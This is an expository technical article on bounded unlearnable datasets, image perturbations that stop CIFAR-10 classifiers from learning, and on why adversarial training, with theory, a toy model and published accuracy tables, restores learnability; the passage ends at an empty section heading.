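# Why adversarial training and JPEG compression can restore learnability of bounded unlearnable datasets

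## What a bounded unlearnable dataset is and why models fail on it

An unlearnable dataset is a set of correctly labelled images with small perturbations chosen so that a neural network trained on them classifies ordinary images badly. The perturbed images look normal to people. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea as a defence against web scraping. Someone could perturb a photograph before posting it, so that a company that later collected it without consent would gain nothing by training on it. Researchers also call this an availability attack, generalization attack or delusive attack.

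When the perturbations are small, two techniques that predate unlearnable datasets recover most of the lost accuracy. One is adversarial training, in which the network trains on the version of each image with the highest loss within a small radius of the original. The other is compressing the images as JPEGs before training.

The protector perturbs the data before releasing it. Some papers call the protector the attacker, and others call it the defender. The trainer collects the data, trains on it and wants high clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed test images. Most experiments use ResNet-18, a convolutional network of moderate size, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so guessing scores 10%. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 94.77% after training on the original CIFAR-10 and 19.93% after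 training on the perturbed version.

### The protector's problem

Let x_i be the training images, y_i their labels and δ_i the perturbations. Let F be the trainer's network, θ its weights and 𝓛 its loss. The protector wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

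The second line describes ordinary training, in which the trainer finds weights that fit the perturbed images. In the first line, the protector tries to make those weights perform as badly as possible on clean images from the distribution 𝒟. The protector has to choose δ without knowing the trainer's architecture or training procedure, and cannot change δ after release.

Nobody solves this optimization problem exactly for a deep network. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that a single gradient step on δ would require unrolling the entire training run and differentiating through it. Every practical method therefore either approximates the solution or avoids the problem.

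The standard experiment also gives the protector a large advantage because it perturbs every training image. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) perturbed only 80% of CIFAR-10 with one of the best-known methods, and clean accuracy still reached 86.63%.

### How large the perturbation may be

The budget ε caps the size of each δ_i in some norm. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual limit is ε = 8/255, so no red, green or blue value changes by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Huang and colleagues took this limit from earlier work on adversarial examples, in which researchers treat changes of that size as imperceptible. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, typical limits on CIFAR-10 are 1 and √d·6/255 (about 1.30), where d = 3,072 is the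 number of values in an image. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, so with a budget of 1, the protector can change one pixel per image to any colour.

These limits allow changes of almost the same Euclidean length. A perturbation that uses its full 8/255 at every value has a length of about 1.74, and turning one black pixel white has a length of √3, or about 1.73. The first change is spread thinly over the whole image, while the second is concentrated in one pixel.

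Unbounded methods such as CUDA, which filters each image with a convolution, set no fixed limit on how much the image changes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that when CUDA was limited to 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.45%, compared with 91.45% for training on clean data, so CUDA's strength depends on making larger changes.

### How protectors make the perturbations

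Error-minimising perturbations (EM), from Huang and colleagues, turn the first line of the problem around. The protector lowers the training loss instead of raising the clean loss. The method needs a surrogate model f′, a stand-in for the trainer's network, which starts from random weights. The protector trains f′ for a few steps on the current perturbed images, then moves each image x′ downhill on the loss,

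$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f'(x'_t),y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π_ε clips the result back into the budget. The two phases alternate until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. A standard adversarial attack has a plus sign where this update has a minus. Huang and colleagues' intuition was that an example whose loss is already near zero leaves a network with nothing to learn from it.

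EM fails against adversarial training, so *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces robust error-minimising perturbations (REM). The protector trains the surrogate adversarially and chooses perturbations that minimise its loss after an adversary has altered the perturbed image.

Targeted adversarial perturbations (TAP), from Fowl and colleagues, use a surrogate fully trained on clean data, with fixed weights θ*. The protector minimises 𝓛(F(x_i + δ_i; θ*), g(y_i)), where g maps every class to a different class. For example, the surrogate classifies a picture of a hen as an ostrich, while the picture is still labelled "hen". The number of gradient steps matters, because Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximising noise with 20 steps per image and networks still learned from the images. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps, and clean accuracy dropped to 7.25%.

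The remaining families need no surrogate. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces linearly separable patterns (LSP). The protector assigns each class its own corner of a hypercube, draws random points around each corner, expands every coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, and scales the result down to the budget. This takes under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with roughly an hour for EM. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) introduces autoregressive perturbations (AR), which are textures generated by simple recursive processes that compute each value from its neighbours. The same processes work for any dataset or image size. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) makes a large change to one pixel in each image, at the same position for all images of a class.

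### The shortcut explanation

Shortcut learning is the usual explanation for why such different methods have the same effect. A shortcut is an easily learned pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is missing from clean test images. A natural example is a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Yu and colleagues argued that the perturbations are artificial shortcuts, too faint for people to notice. On this view, the network learns the perturbation, contrary to the intuition that it has nothing to learn.

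When Fowl and colleagues gave each image its own random noise at 8/255, clean accuracy was still 90.52%. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) gave every image of a class the same random noise, and clean accuracy fell to 10.03%. Both experiments used the same noise budget, but only noise shared within a class predicts the label.

To test this explanation, Liu, Zhao and Larson trained networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on clean and perturbed test images. The EM-trained network scored 99.85% on perturbed images and 16.77% on clean ones. TAP, LSP, AR and OPS all gave at least 99.8% on perturbed images and less than 18% on clean ones. Not all twelve methods they tried followed this pattern. TensorClog, which is known to be weak at small budgets, left clean accuracy at 87.86%, and Hypocritical left it at 73.06%.

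They also compressed the perturbed test images, and accuracy fell to near chance. They took this as confirmation that the networks had been using the perturbations. This evidence is less convincing, because the TensorClog network, which had clearly learned image content, also fell to 24.16% on the processed test images. Some of the drop must therefore come from testing a network on degraded images of a kind absent from its training.

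To separate the effect of the perturbation from that of its image more clearly, Liu, Chen and Zhang added perturbations drawn at random from the training set to clean test images, and counted a prediction as correct when it matched the perturbation's label. The AR-trained network scored 99.52%, so its predictions depended almost entirely on the perturbation. The REM-trained network scored only 17.97%, although REM networks score 99.97% when each perturbation stays with its own image. REM perturbations seem to depend on the image for which the protector computed them, so "pattern added on top" is too simple a description of them.

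TAP is also a poor fit for the definition of a shortcut, because its patterns are features of a wrong class and therefore occur in clean test images. A network that has learned to label ostrich features "hen" will misclassify real ostriches, so accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from random guessing. Fowl and colleagues tested whether the patterns were real features by relabelling the perturbed images with the surrogate's wrong predictions. Networks trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as networks trained on clean data.

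### Linear separability, and what the network learns besides

Yu and colleagues made the shortcut account more precise by fitting a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. They subtracted the clean images from the perturbed ones and gave each perturbation the label of its image. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on EM and on targeted adversarial perturbations, and 91.5% on untargeted ones, compared with 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. A linear rule can therefore link EM perturbations to labels even when every image receives its own perturbation, a case in which Huang and colleagues had thought there was no explicit correlation.

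LSP tested whether linear separability alone makes training fail, using perturbations built with no other design goal. Clean accuracy fell to 13.54%, and Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient to make training fail. In their ablation, however, perturbations made without the step that expands coordinates into patches were just as separable, but ordinary random crops and flips during training were enough to keep clean accuracy high. The perturbations therefore have to remain separable after whatever processing the trainer applies to the images.

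Perturbations do not have to be linearly separable to make a dataset unlearnable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear fit on newer perturbations and found that it reached only 39.58% accuracy on AR, below the 53.88% their classifier reached on clean images, although AR is among the more damaging perturbations. A small two-layer convolutional network does separate the AR patterns, so "simple for the kind of network being trained" is a better description than "linear", though a vaguer one.

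The same group tested whether a network that fails on clean images has learned anything about them. They froze all but the last layer of each perturbation-trained network and refitted that layer on 5,000 clean images, a method called deep feature reweighting. Random, untrained features reached 35.97% accuracy. TAP-trained features reached 69.99% and AR-trained features 58.73%, while EM-trained features scored only slightly higher than random ones. The table gives percentages for the six families. The test accuracies come from Liu, Zhao and Larson, and the last two columns come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

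| Perturbation | Norm | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on perturbed test images | Linear fit to the perturbations | Clean accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | ℓ∞ | 16.77 | 99.85 | 100 | 39.56 |
| REM | ℓ∞ | 26.04 | 99.97 | 100 | 41.02 |
| TAP | ℓ∞ | 11.63 | 100.0 | 100 | 69.99 |
| LSP | ℓ2 | 15.29 | 100.0 | 100 | 43.31 |
| AR | ℓ2 | 16.37 | 99.94 | 39.58 | 58.73 |
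| OPS | ℓ0 | 17.50 | 99.83 | 99.93 | 47.70 |

The reweighted figures are the best over all stages of training, and for AR the peak came early, before the synthetic texture dominated the features. Reweighting is more useful for diagnosis than for practical recovery, since Yu and colleagues got 82.6% by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, the same number of images (5,000) as the reweighting used. Still, the result rules out the strong version of the shortcut explanation, that the network learns only the shortcut. For TAP, the useful features improved as training went on, while the network's own clean accuracy stayed very low.

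### Linearisation and mutual information

Two papers from 2026 look for a cause more general than separability. Liu, Chen and Zhang propose that the perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which has too little capacity to represent what is in a photograph. They measure this indirectly, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks a trained network by moving every pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM works best where the network is locally close to linear, so they take a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of more linear behaviour. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half the images perturbed and compared them with networks trained on the clean half alone. For all eight perturbations, the networks trained with perturbed images lost more accuracy under FGSM, by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points at a step of 1/255.

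AR is on that list, at 25.15 points. This is consistent with the separability result, which describes the perturbations rather than the linearisation of the network after training.

Whether linearisation causes the failure is harder to establish. When half the data was perturbed with the linear-surrogate method, the network was more vulnerable to FGSM but scored 89.73% on clean images, slightly more than the network trained on the clean half alone. A network can therefore score high on the FGSM measure and still classify well. A network that relies on faint patterns would also be easy to fool with faint changes, whether or not it was linear. The method itself is better evidence that linearisation matters, since it computes perturbations using only a linear surrogate, takes about 40 seconds, and reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77%.

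Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, think that linear shortcuts cannot fully explain why models fail on unlearnable data. Linear classifiers trained on such data still exceed 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, while deep networks fall to about 10%. Depth makes the damage worse. Training on TAP instead of clean data barely changed the accuracy of a two-layer fully connected network (55.78% against 56.15%), but lowered ResNet-18's from 94.45% to 11.21%.

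Their alternative is mutual information, a measure of how much one random variable reveals about another. They estimate it between the features a trained network computes from clean images and those it computes from the perturbed versions. The estimate is 0.712 for training on clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for EM and 0.562 for AR. Across ten perturbations, the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.78. This falls to about 0.57 without the two extremes, which are random noise and a new perturbation designed to lower mutual information. Mutual information is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, though three other estimators showed a similar trend.

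Zhu and colleagues describe TAP as poorly separable, close to clean data, whereas Yu and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had earlier found its perturbations perfectly separable. The findings likely differ because the linear models were fitted to different data. Zhu and colleagues examined whole perturbed images as well as bare perturbations, and a pattern that is easy to separate on its own can be hard to find once it is added to a photograph. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran into this when they tried to remove shortcuts by projecting out the directions that a linear model had learned from perturbed images, and the method did little against TAP.

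The mutual-information account is otherwise compatible with the shortcut explanation and nearly restates it. If a network responds to the perturbation instead of the picture, its features for the clean and perturbed versions will have less in common. The account also explains why depth matters, since a deep network, unlike a shallow one, can turn a change of 8/255 into a large change in its features.

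The perturbation does not erase the photograph in any of these accounts. Liu, Chen and Zhang, who want the protection to work, accept that perturbed images inevitably keep their visual features and that ways of learning from them will always exist. A trainer can damage the shortcut in the data with JPEG compression, or use adversarial training to stop the network from relying on it.

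## How adversarial training recovers accuracy

Very small changes to a photograph's pixels can make a trained network misclassify it. Researchers developed adversarial training, which trains the network on images changed in this way, to make it harder to fool. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao et al. (2021) proposed the same procedure for training data that a protector has already perturbed. They tested it on six kinds of perturbation and proved a bound that explains why it should work. Huang et al. and Fowl et al. tried it on their own perturbations at about the same time.

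### The training procedure

Let x̂_i = x_i + δ_i be the perturbed image that the trainer receives. The trainer chooses a radius r, which need not equal the protector's budget ε, and looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\xi_i\|_p\le r}\ \mathcal{L}(F(\hat{x}_i+\xi_i;\theta),y_i).$$

For each image, the inner maximisation finds the additional change ξ_i that most increases the network's loss. The outer minimisation fits the weights to these changed images. The trainer thus minimises the adversarial risk on the perturbed data.

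Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). In the ℓ∞ norm, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of perturbed images and draw a random starting change ξ for each, with every value between −r and r.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value of ξ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
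3. Clip every value of ξ back to the range from −r to r, and clip the changed image to valid pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights with one ordinary training step on the changed images x̂ + ξ, discard ξ, and take the next batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\xi_{t+1}=\Pi_r\big(\xi_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\xi}\mathcal{L}(F(\hat{x}+\xi_t;\theta),y))\big).$$

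The trainer's attack is the EM update with the sign reversed, so it changes each image to increase the loss. When the dataset's perturbation keeps the loss low, removing it is one effective way to do this. The trainer does not need to know what the perturbation looks like, because the network's gradient points to whatever the network currently relies on.

Tao and colleagues used seven steps of size r/5, which together can cover 1.4 times the radius r. With r = 8/255, each step changes a pixel value by 1.6 on the 0–255 scale. Taking seven steps means each batch needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Liu, Zhao and Larson found that, on CIFAR-10, training on compressed images took one-seventh as long as adversarial training.

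### Why the procedure limits the loss on clean images

The protector moved each clean image by at most ε, so the clean image lies within ε of the perturbed one. Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues follows from this observation. Suppose that r is at least ε and that both parties measure size in the same norm. Then, for any classifier f:

1. The clean image is x_i = x̂_i − δ_i. The change −δ_i has the same size as δ_i, which is at most ε and therefore at most r.
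2. The inner maximum therefore includes −δ_i among the changes it considers. A maximum is at least as large as any single value, so the loss on the clean image x_i is no larger than the worst-case loss around x̂_i.
3. Averaging over all images gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y_i)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{\|\xi_i\|\le r}\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}_i+\xi_i),y_i).$$

The left side is the loss on the clean images, which the trainer never sees, and the right side is what the trainer minimises. The argument does not depend on the architecture, the loss or how the protector chose the perturbations.

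Tao and colleagues state the theorem for distributions instead of finite datasets. They measure how far the perturbed distribution is from the clean one with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest distance between paired points when the two distributions are matched to make that distance as small as possible. Points with different labels count as infinitely far apart, so the perturbation cannot change labels. The distance is symmetric, so if the perturbed distribution lies within ε of the clean one, the clean one also lies within ε of the perturbed one. The risk on clean data is therefore at most the highest risk on any distribution within ε of the perturbed one. That highest risk equals the adversarial risk on the perturbed distribution, because the worst distribution within ε moves each image to the worst point within ε of it.

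The inequality also shows why a network that depends on the shortcut is a poor solution under adversarial training. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a network that misclassifies 80% of the clean training images must have an adversarial error of at least 80% on the perturbed ones, even if it classifies every perturbed image correctly before the adversary changes it. Ordinary training would not change that network, since its training error is already zero, but adversarial training would keep changing it.

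### When the bound helps

The trainer's radius r has to be at least as large as the protector's budget ε. If r is smaller than ε, the clean image can lie outside the region the trainer searches, and the inequality can fail. If r is much larger than ε, the inequality still holds but becomes loose, because the trainer is also preparing the network for changes far worse than removing the perturbation.

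The choice of norm also matters, because the region that the trainer searches has to contain −δ_i. This can sometimes happen even when the trainer and the perturbation use different norms. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 4.6/255, so it fits inside an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but a perturbation of the same length concentrated in one pixel does not fit.

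Training also has to reach a low adversarial risk, which the theorem does not guarantee. The inequality holds for every classifier, even one that has learned nothing. For example, a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10 has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on every image, and it satisfies the bound with equality. If the best network that training can find still fails on 40% of the worst-case images, the theorem guarantees only 60% accuracy on the clean ones.

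The bound has two further gaps in practice. PGD may miss the worst-case perturbation, so the training loss can underestimate the adversarial risk, and a low value does not strictly guarantee a low clean loss. The finite version of the argument also covers only the training images, whereas clean accuracy is measured on new ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on generalisation, as most machine learning does. They also suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which uses provable limits on the worst case.

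### Which features the network learns

Theorem 1 bounds the clean loss but doesn't describe which features the network uses to classify. To study this, Tao and colleagues analyse a toy problem with two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, in which every input has one strong feature and d weak ones. Each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The strong feature has mean y and each weak feature has mean yη, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for classification, but thousands together are very informative. The protector can shift any feature by up to ε = 2η, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean but barely changes the strong feature.

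One formula gives every accuracy in this model. Write μ = (1, η, …, η) for the clean means and consider a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. On clean data, y(w·x) is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Standard training gives the best classifier for the data it receives, and the weights of that classifier are proportional to the means of the training data.

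With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 40,000, training on clean data gives w·μ = 1 + 40,000 × 0.0001 = 5 and ‖w‖₂ = √5, so the accuracy is Φ(2.236), or 98.7%.

If the protector reverses the weak features, their means in the training data become −yη, and standard training learns w = (1, −0.01, …, −0.01). On clean data, the unaltered strong feature contributes 1 to w·μ, but the 40,000 weak features together contribute −4, so w·μ = −3, while ‖w‖₂ is still √5. The accuracy is Φ(−1.342), or 9.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

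Adversarial training changes the weights because an adversary can exploit each of them. Within an ℓ∞ radius r, the worst change shifts every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. If m is the vector of means in the training data, the best robust classifier maximises (w·m − r‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂, and the solution is

$$w_i\ \propto\ \mathrm{sign}(m_i)\,\max(|m_i|-r,\,0).$$

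In adversarial training with radius r, each feature keeps only the part of its mean that exceeds r. Tao and colleagues prove this for r = 2η, which is 0.02 here. The reversed features have means of size 0.01, below the radius, so they get zero weight and only the strong feature is left. Clean accuracy rises from 9.0% to Φ(1), or 84.1%.

The protector can instead strengthen the weak features, giving them means of 3yη. Standard training then relies on them too much. Here w·μ = 1 + 12 = 13 and ‖w‖₂ = √37, so accuracy is Φ(2.137), or 98.4%. Adversarial training keeps the weak features but subtracts what the protector added, lowering their means from 0.03 to their clean value of 0.01. It also lowers the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.98. The weights are then almost exactly those of the best clean classifier, and accuracy is 98.7%.

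| Training data | Mean of the weak features | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed | −0.01 | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | 0.03 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The first row shows that adversarial training also discards the weak features of clean data, although they are useful there. The trainer loses these useful features whether or not a protector has modified the data.

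The model helps explain the mechanisms but gives poor estimates of the size of their effects. With σ = 1, strengthening lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points for any number of weak features, while the corresponding perturbations of real images can lower it far more. The model also leaves out shortcuts made of patterns that clean images do not contain, such as random noise shared within a class. The same formulas cover these shortcuts if the weak features have a clean mean of zero and the protector shifts them to 0.02. Standard training then reaches Φ(1/√17), or 59.6%. Adversarial training with r = 0.02 removes the pattern and reaches 84.1%, which is the best possible accuracy in that version because the weak features carry no information.

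### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested six perturbations. L2C ("learning to confuse"), which other papers call Deep Confuse, is an earlier method by Feng and colleagues that trains a separate network to produce the perturbations. The other five, P1 to P5, are simpler. P1 pushes each image towards a wrong class, as TAP does, and P2 pushes it further towards its correct class. P3 and P4 do the same with a single perturbation for each class. P5 adds one random pattern per class. L2C took 7,412 minutes, more than five days, to perturb CIFAR-10. P1 to P4 took between 30 and 39 minutes, and P5 took six seconds.

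The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy in percent, with ε = 8/255. Random-noise training adds uniform noise of up to 8/255 to every image. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses less extreme changes than the worst ones PGD can find.

| Training data | Standard training | Random-noise training | Adversarial training with PGD | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 87.43 |
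| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 85.51 |
| P1, towards a wrong class | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 86.05 |
| P2, towards the correct class | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 88.98 |
| P3, P1 with one pattern per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 84.39 |
| P4, P2 with one pattern per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 84.22 |
| P5, random pattern per class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 87.78 |

Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy to at least 82.84% on every perturbed dataset. Most of the remaining gap to 94.62% also appears with adversarial training on clean data, which gives 85.18%.

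Adversarial training did better on P2 and P3 than on clean data. For P2 this agrees with the toy model, where adversarial training works better on strengthened features than on clean ones. The protector has already made each image easier, so the trainer's attack leaves it less difficult than the same attack on the clean image would. The differences are small, though, and Tao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so chance could also explain them.

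Under standard training, P1 lowers accuracy more than P2, as the toy model predicts for reversed and strengthened features. But P2 still lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points, far more than the model allows. P4 also strengthens the correct class, and it leaves accuracy near 14%. A pattern shared by all images of a class seems to act more like a new feature than a stronger version of an old one.

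Adversarial training also helped in other settings, though Tao and colleagues report most of these results only as graphs. It improved clean accuracy with perturbations bounded in the ℓ2 norm, on a two-class subset of ImageNet with ε = 0.1, and on several other architectures except DenseNet-121, where P5 had done no damage. It also helped when networks learned features from unlabelled images by predicting how far each image had been rotated. The perturbations degraded these features, and adversarial training repaired them.

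### Why random noise does not work

Random-noise training and adversarial training use changes of the same maximum size, but on P1 random noise raised accuracy by 1.62 percentage points and adversarial training raised it by 68.48. The difference comes from the number of dimensions. Suppose a linear detector's weights equal the perturbation, whose 3,072 values are all +ε or −ε. The perturbation then adds 3,072ε² to the detector's output. Uniform noise between −ε and ε raises the output at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel. Their total has a standard deviation of 32ε², about 1% of the perturbation's contribution. Adversarial training instead trains on approximations of the worst-case change. For this detector, that change is the perturbation with its signs reversed, which removes the whole contribution.

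The proof of Theorem 1 fails for random noise because it relies on a maximum. The maximum loss over the region around x̂_i is at least as large as the loss on the clean image, since the clean image lies in that region. The average loss over the region can be smaller than the loss on the clean image, and random samples will almost never land near that image.

In the toy model, adding equal and independent Gaussian noise to every feature leaves the means unchanged and raises all the variances by the same amount. The best linear classifier stays the same, so accuracy on the reversed data would stay at 9.0%. P5 is the only perturbation in the table against which noise helped much, and accuracy there reached only 27.56%, far below the 84.57% from adversarial training.

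### How large the trainer's radius should be

A trainer who suspects that a dataset is perturbed may not know the perturbation budget ε. Tao and colleagues varied the adversarial training radius for ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and found that the best radius was below the budget for every perturbation. It was about 0.25 for P1 and P2 and about 0.4 for P3 and P4. Against P5, a radius of about 0.1 already removed much of the damage. Too large a radius reduced accuracy slightly, while too small a radius left the perturbation effective.

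Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, made a similar sweep in the ℓ∞ norm. The protector's budget was 8/255, and they switched off the usual random crops and flips, which lowers all the figures. For EM perturbations with a separate perturbation for each image, clean accuracy was:

| Trainer's radius (in units of 1/255) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.09 |
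| 1 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 10.13 |
| 3 | 18.64 |
| 4 | 69.92 |
| 6 | 76.53 |
| 8 | 72.13 |
| 12 | 67.23 |
| 16 | 61.70 |

As the training radius r increases, accuracy stays near chance up to a quarter of the budget ε, jumps by 51 percentage points between 3/255 and 4/255, and peaks at 6/255. Accuracy falls at larger radii because the network learns to resist larger changes than it needs to. The condition r ≥ ε in Theorem 1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a trainer who only wants clean accuracy does better with a radius somewhat below the budget.

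In the toy model, adversarial training can recover accuracy with a radius smaller than the protector's budget. The protector uses half the budget to cancel each weak feature and the other half to build a reversed version of size η. Training with a radius of η, half the budget, therefore gives the reversed features zero weight and brings accuracy to 84.1%. With a radius of a quarter of the budget, accuracy is only 24%. A pattern absent from clean data is harder to remove because the protector uses the whole budget to build it. In that case, a radius of half the budget brings accuracy to only 67%.

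Zhu, Yu and Gao also worked out when a protector could defeat adversarial training at a given radius. They proved that if a perturbation of some size makes a dataset linearly separable, then a perturbation larger by r can keep it separable after the trainer's attack moves every image by up to r. The extra r makes up for what the attack can undo. On CIFAR-10, a random class pattern at 8/255 let a linear rule classify 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. A protector with a budget of 16/255 should therefore be able to defeat adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, and they cite an earlier experiment in which one did.

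A second theorem in the same paper concerns a protector whose budget is four times the trainer's radius. It has a condition on the radius and the size of the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 holds only at radii above about 48/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao take the failure of adversarial training at 2/255 as confirmation of the theorem. The result matches what the theorem would predict, but the theorem does not cover this experiment because the radius is too small.

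Both theorems prove that a suitable perturbation exists, but EM does not produce one. When the adversarial training radius is 4/255, the protector has 4/255 left, and EM perturbations of that size make 99.87% of the training images linearly separable. Adversarial training at that radius still recovered 69.92% accuracy. Protectors who want a perturbation to withstand adversarial training have to design it for that purpose, as REM does.

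### Results across twelve perturbations

Liu, Zhao and Larson independently tested adversarial training on a wider range of perturbations in their 2023 comparison of countermeasures. The table shows clean accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. The standard budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1 in the ℓ2 norm for LSP and AR, and one pixel for OPS. The last column doubles the ℓ∞ budget to 16/255. The starting accuracies differ somewhat from those in the previous section because the networks come from different training runs.

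| Training data | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.68 | 84.99 | 84.99 |
| EM | 21.05 | 84.80 | 61.58 |
| REM | 25.44 | 82.99 | 80.14 |
| Hypocritical (P2) | 71.54 | 84.91 | 84.90 |
| TAP | 8.17 | 83.31 | 83.35 |
| SEP | 3.85 | 84.12 | 84.07 |
| TensorClog | 88.70 | 84.55 | – |
| Deep Confuse (L2C) | 16.30 | 78.00 | – |
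| ShortcutGen | 33.05 | 76.38 | – |
| NTGA | 42.46 | 70.05 | – |
| LSP | 19.07 | 84.59 | – |
| AR | 13.28 | 83.17 | – |
| OPS | 36.55 | 14.41 | – |

For eight of the twelve perturbations, adversarial training came within about two percentage points of its accuracy on clean data. When the data is harmless, adversarial training only lowers accuracy. On TensorClog, which hardly works at this budget, accuracy fell from 88.70% to 84.55%.

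Accuracy on Deep Confuse, ShortcutGen and NTGA remained 7 to 15 points below the clean figure, even though their perturbations stay within the same budget as EM's. Deep Confuse and ShortcutGen train a network to generate perturbations, while NTGA computes them from a mathematical approximation to very wide networks. These results are consistent with Theorem 1, which does not establish how low an adversarial risk the trainer can reach. It is less clear why these three are harder to counter, particularly since Tao and colleagues reached 82.84% on L2C, compared with 78.00% here for the same method.

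In the last column, the protector's budget doubled while the trainer's radius apparently stayed fixed, since the figure for clean data is the same in both columns. Accuracy fell by 23 points on EM data but did not change on TAP or SEP, a related method that combines several stages of a surrogate's training. In the toy model, a radius of half the budget is enough against reversed features, but patterns absent from clean images need a larger radius. This may explain the difference between TAP and EM, because TAP adds features of a wrong class and EM perturbations are closer to absent patterns. REM does not fit this explanation, since its accuracy fell by only three points.

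### When the perturbation lies outside the trainer's region

Among the perturbations in the table that do serious damage on their own, OPS is the only one that adversarial training made worse. Clean accuracy fell from 36.55% to 14.41% with OPS, whereas adversarial training on EM reached 84.80%. Liu, Zhao and Larson attribute this to the norm. OPS can change a single value by up to 32 times what an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is also too small, because the change can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.73. The clean image therefore lies outside the region that the attack used in training searches, so the attack cannot restore the original pixel and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee about the clean loss.

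The theorem does not cover this case, but that does not explain why adversarial training gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. A likely reason is that a large change to one pixel is a strong feature under either norm. Adversarial training discourages the network from using weak features, including useful ones in the photograph, so the altered pixel remains one of the most reliable predictors of the label.

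Changing the shape of the region can fix this kind of mismatch. Tao and colleagues showed this on a dataset in which each image combines a handwritten 0 or 1 with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matches the class, so networks learn the digit and ignore the vehicle. Shah and colleagues had tried adversarial training on this dataset with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 over the whole image. When the digits were randomised at test time, their networks scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

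Tao and colleagues instead let the attack change the digit without restriction and barred it from changing the photograph. Accuracy with randomised digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2% on three architectures. They had to know where the shortcut was to choose which region the attack could change. A trainer facing OPS would need to find which pixel the protector had altered for each class.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

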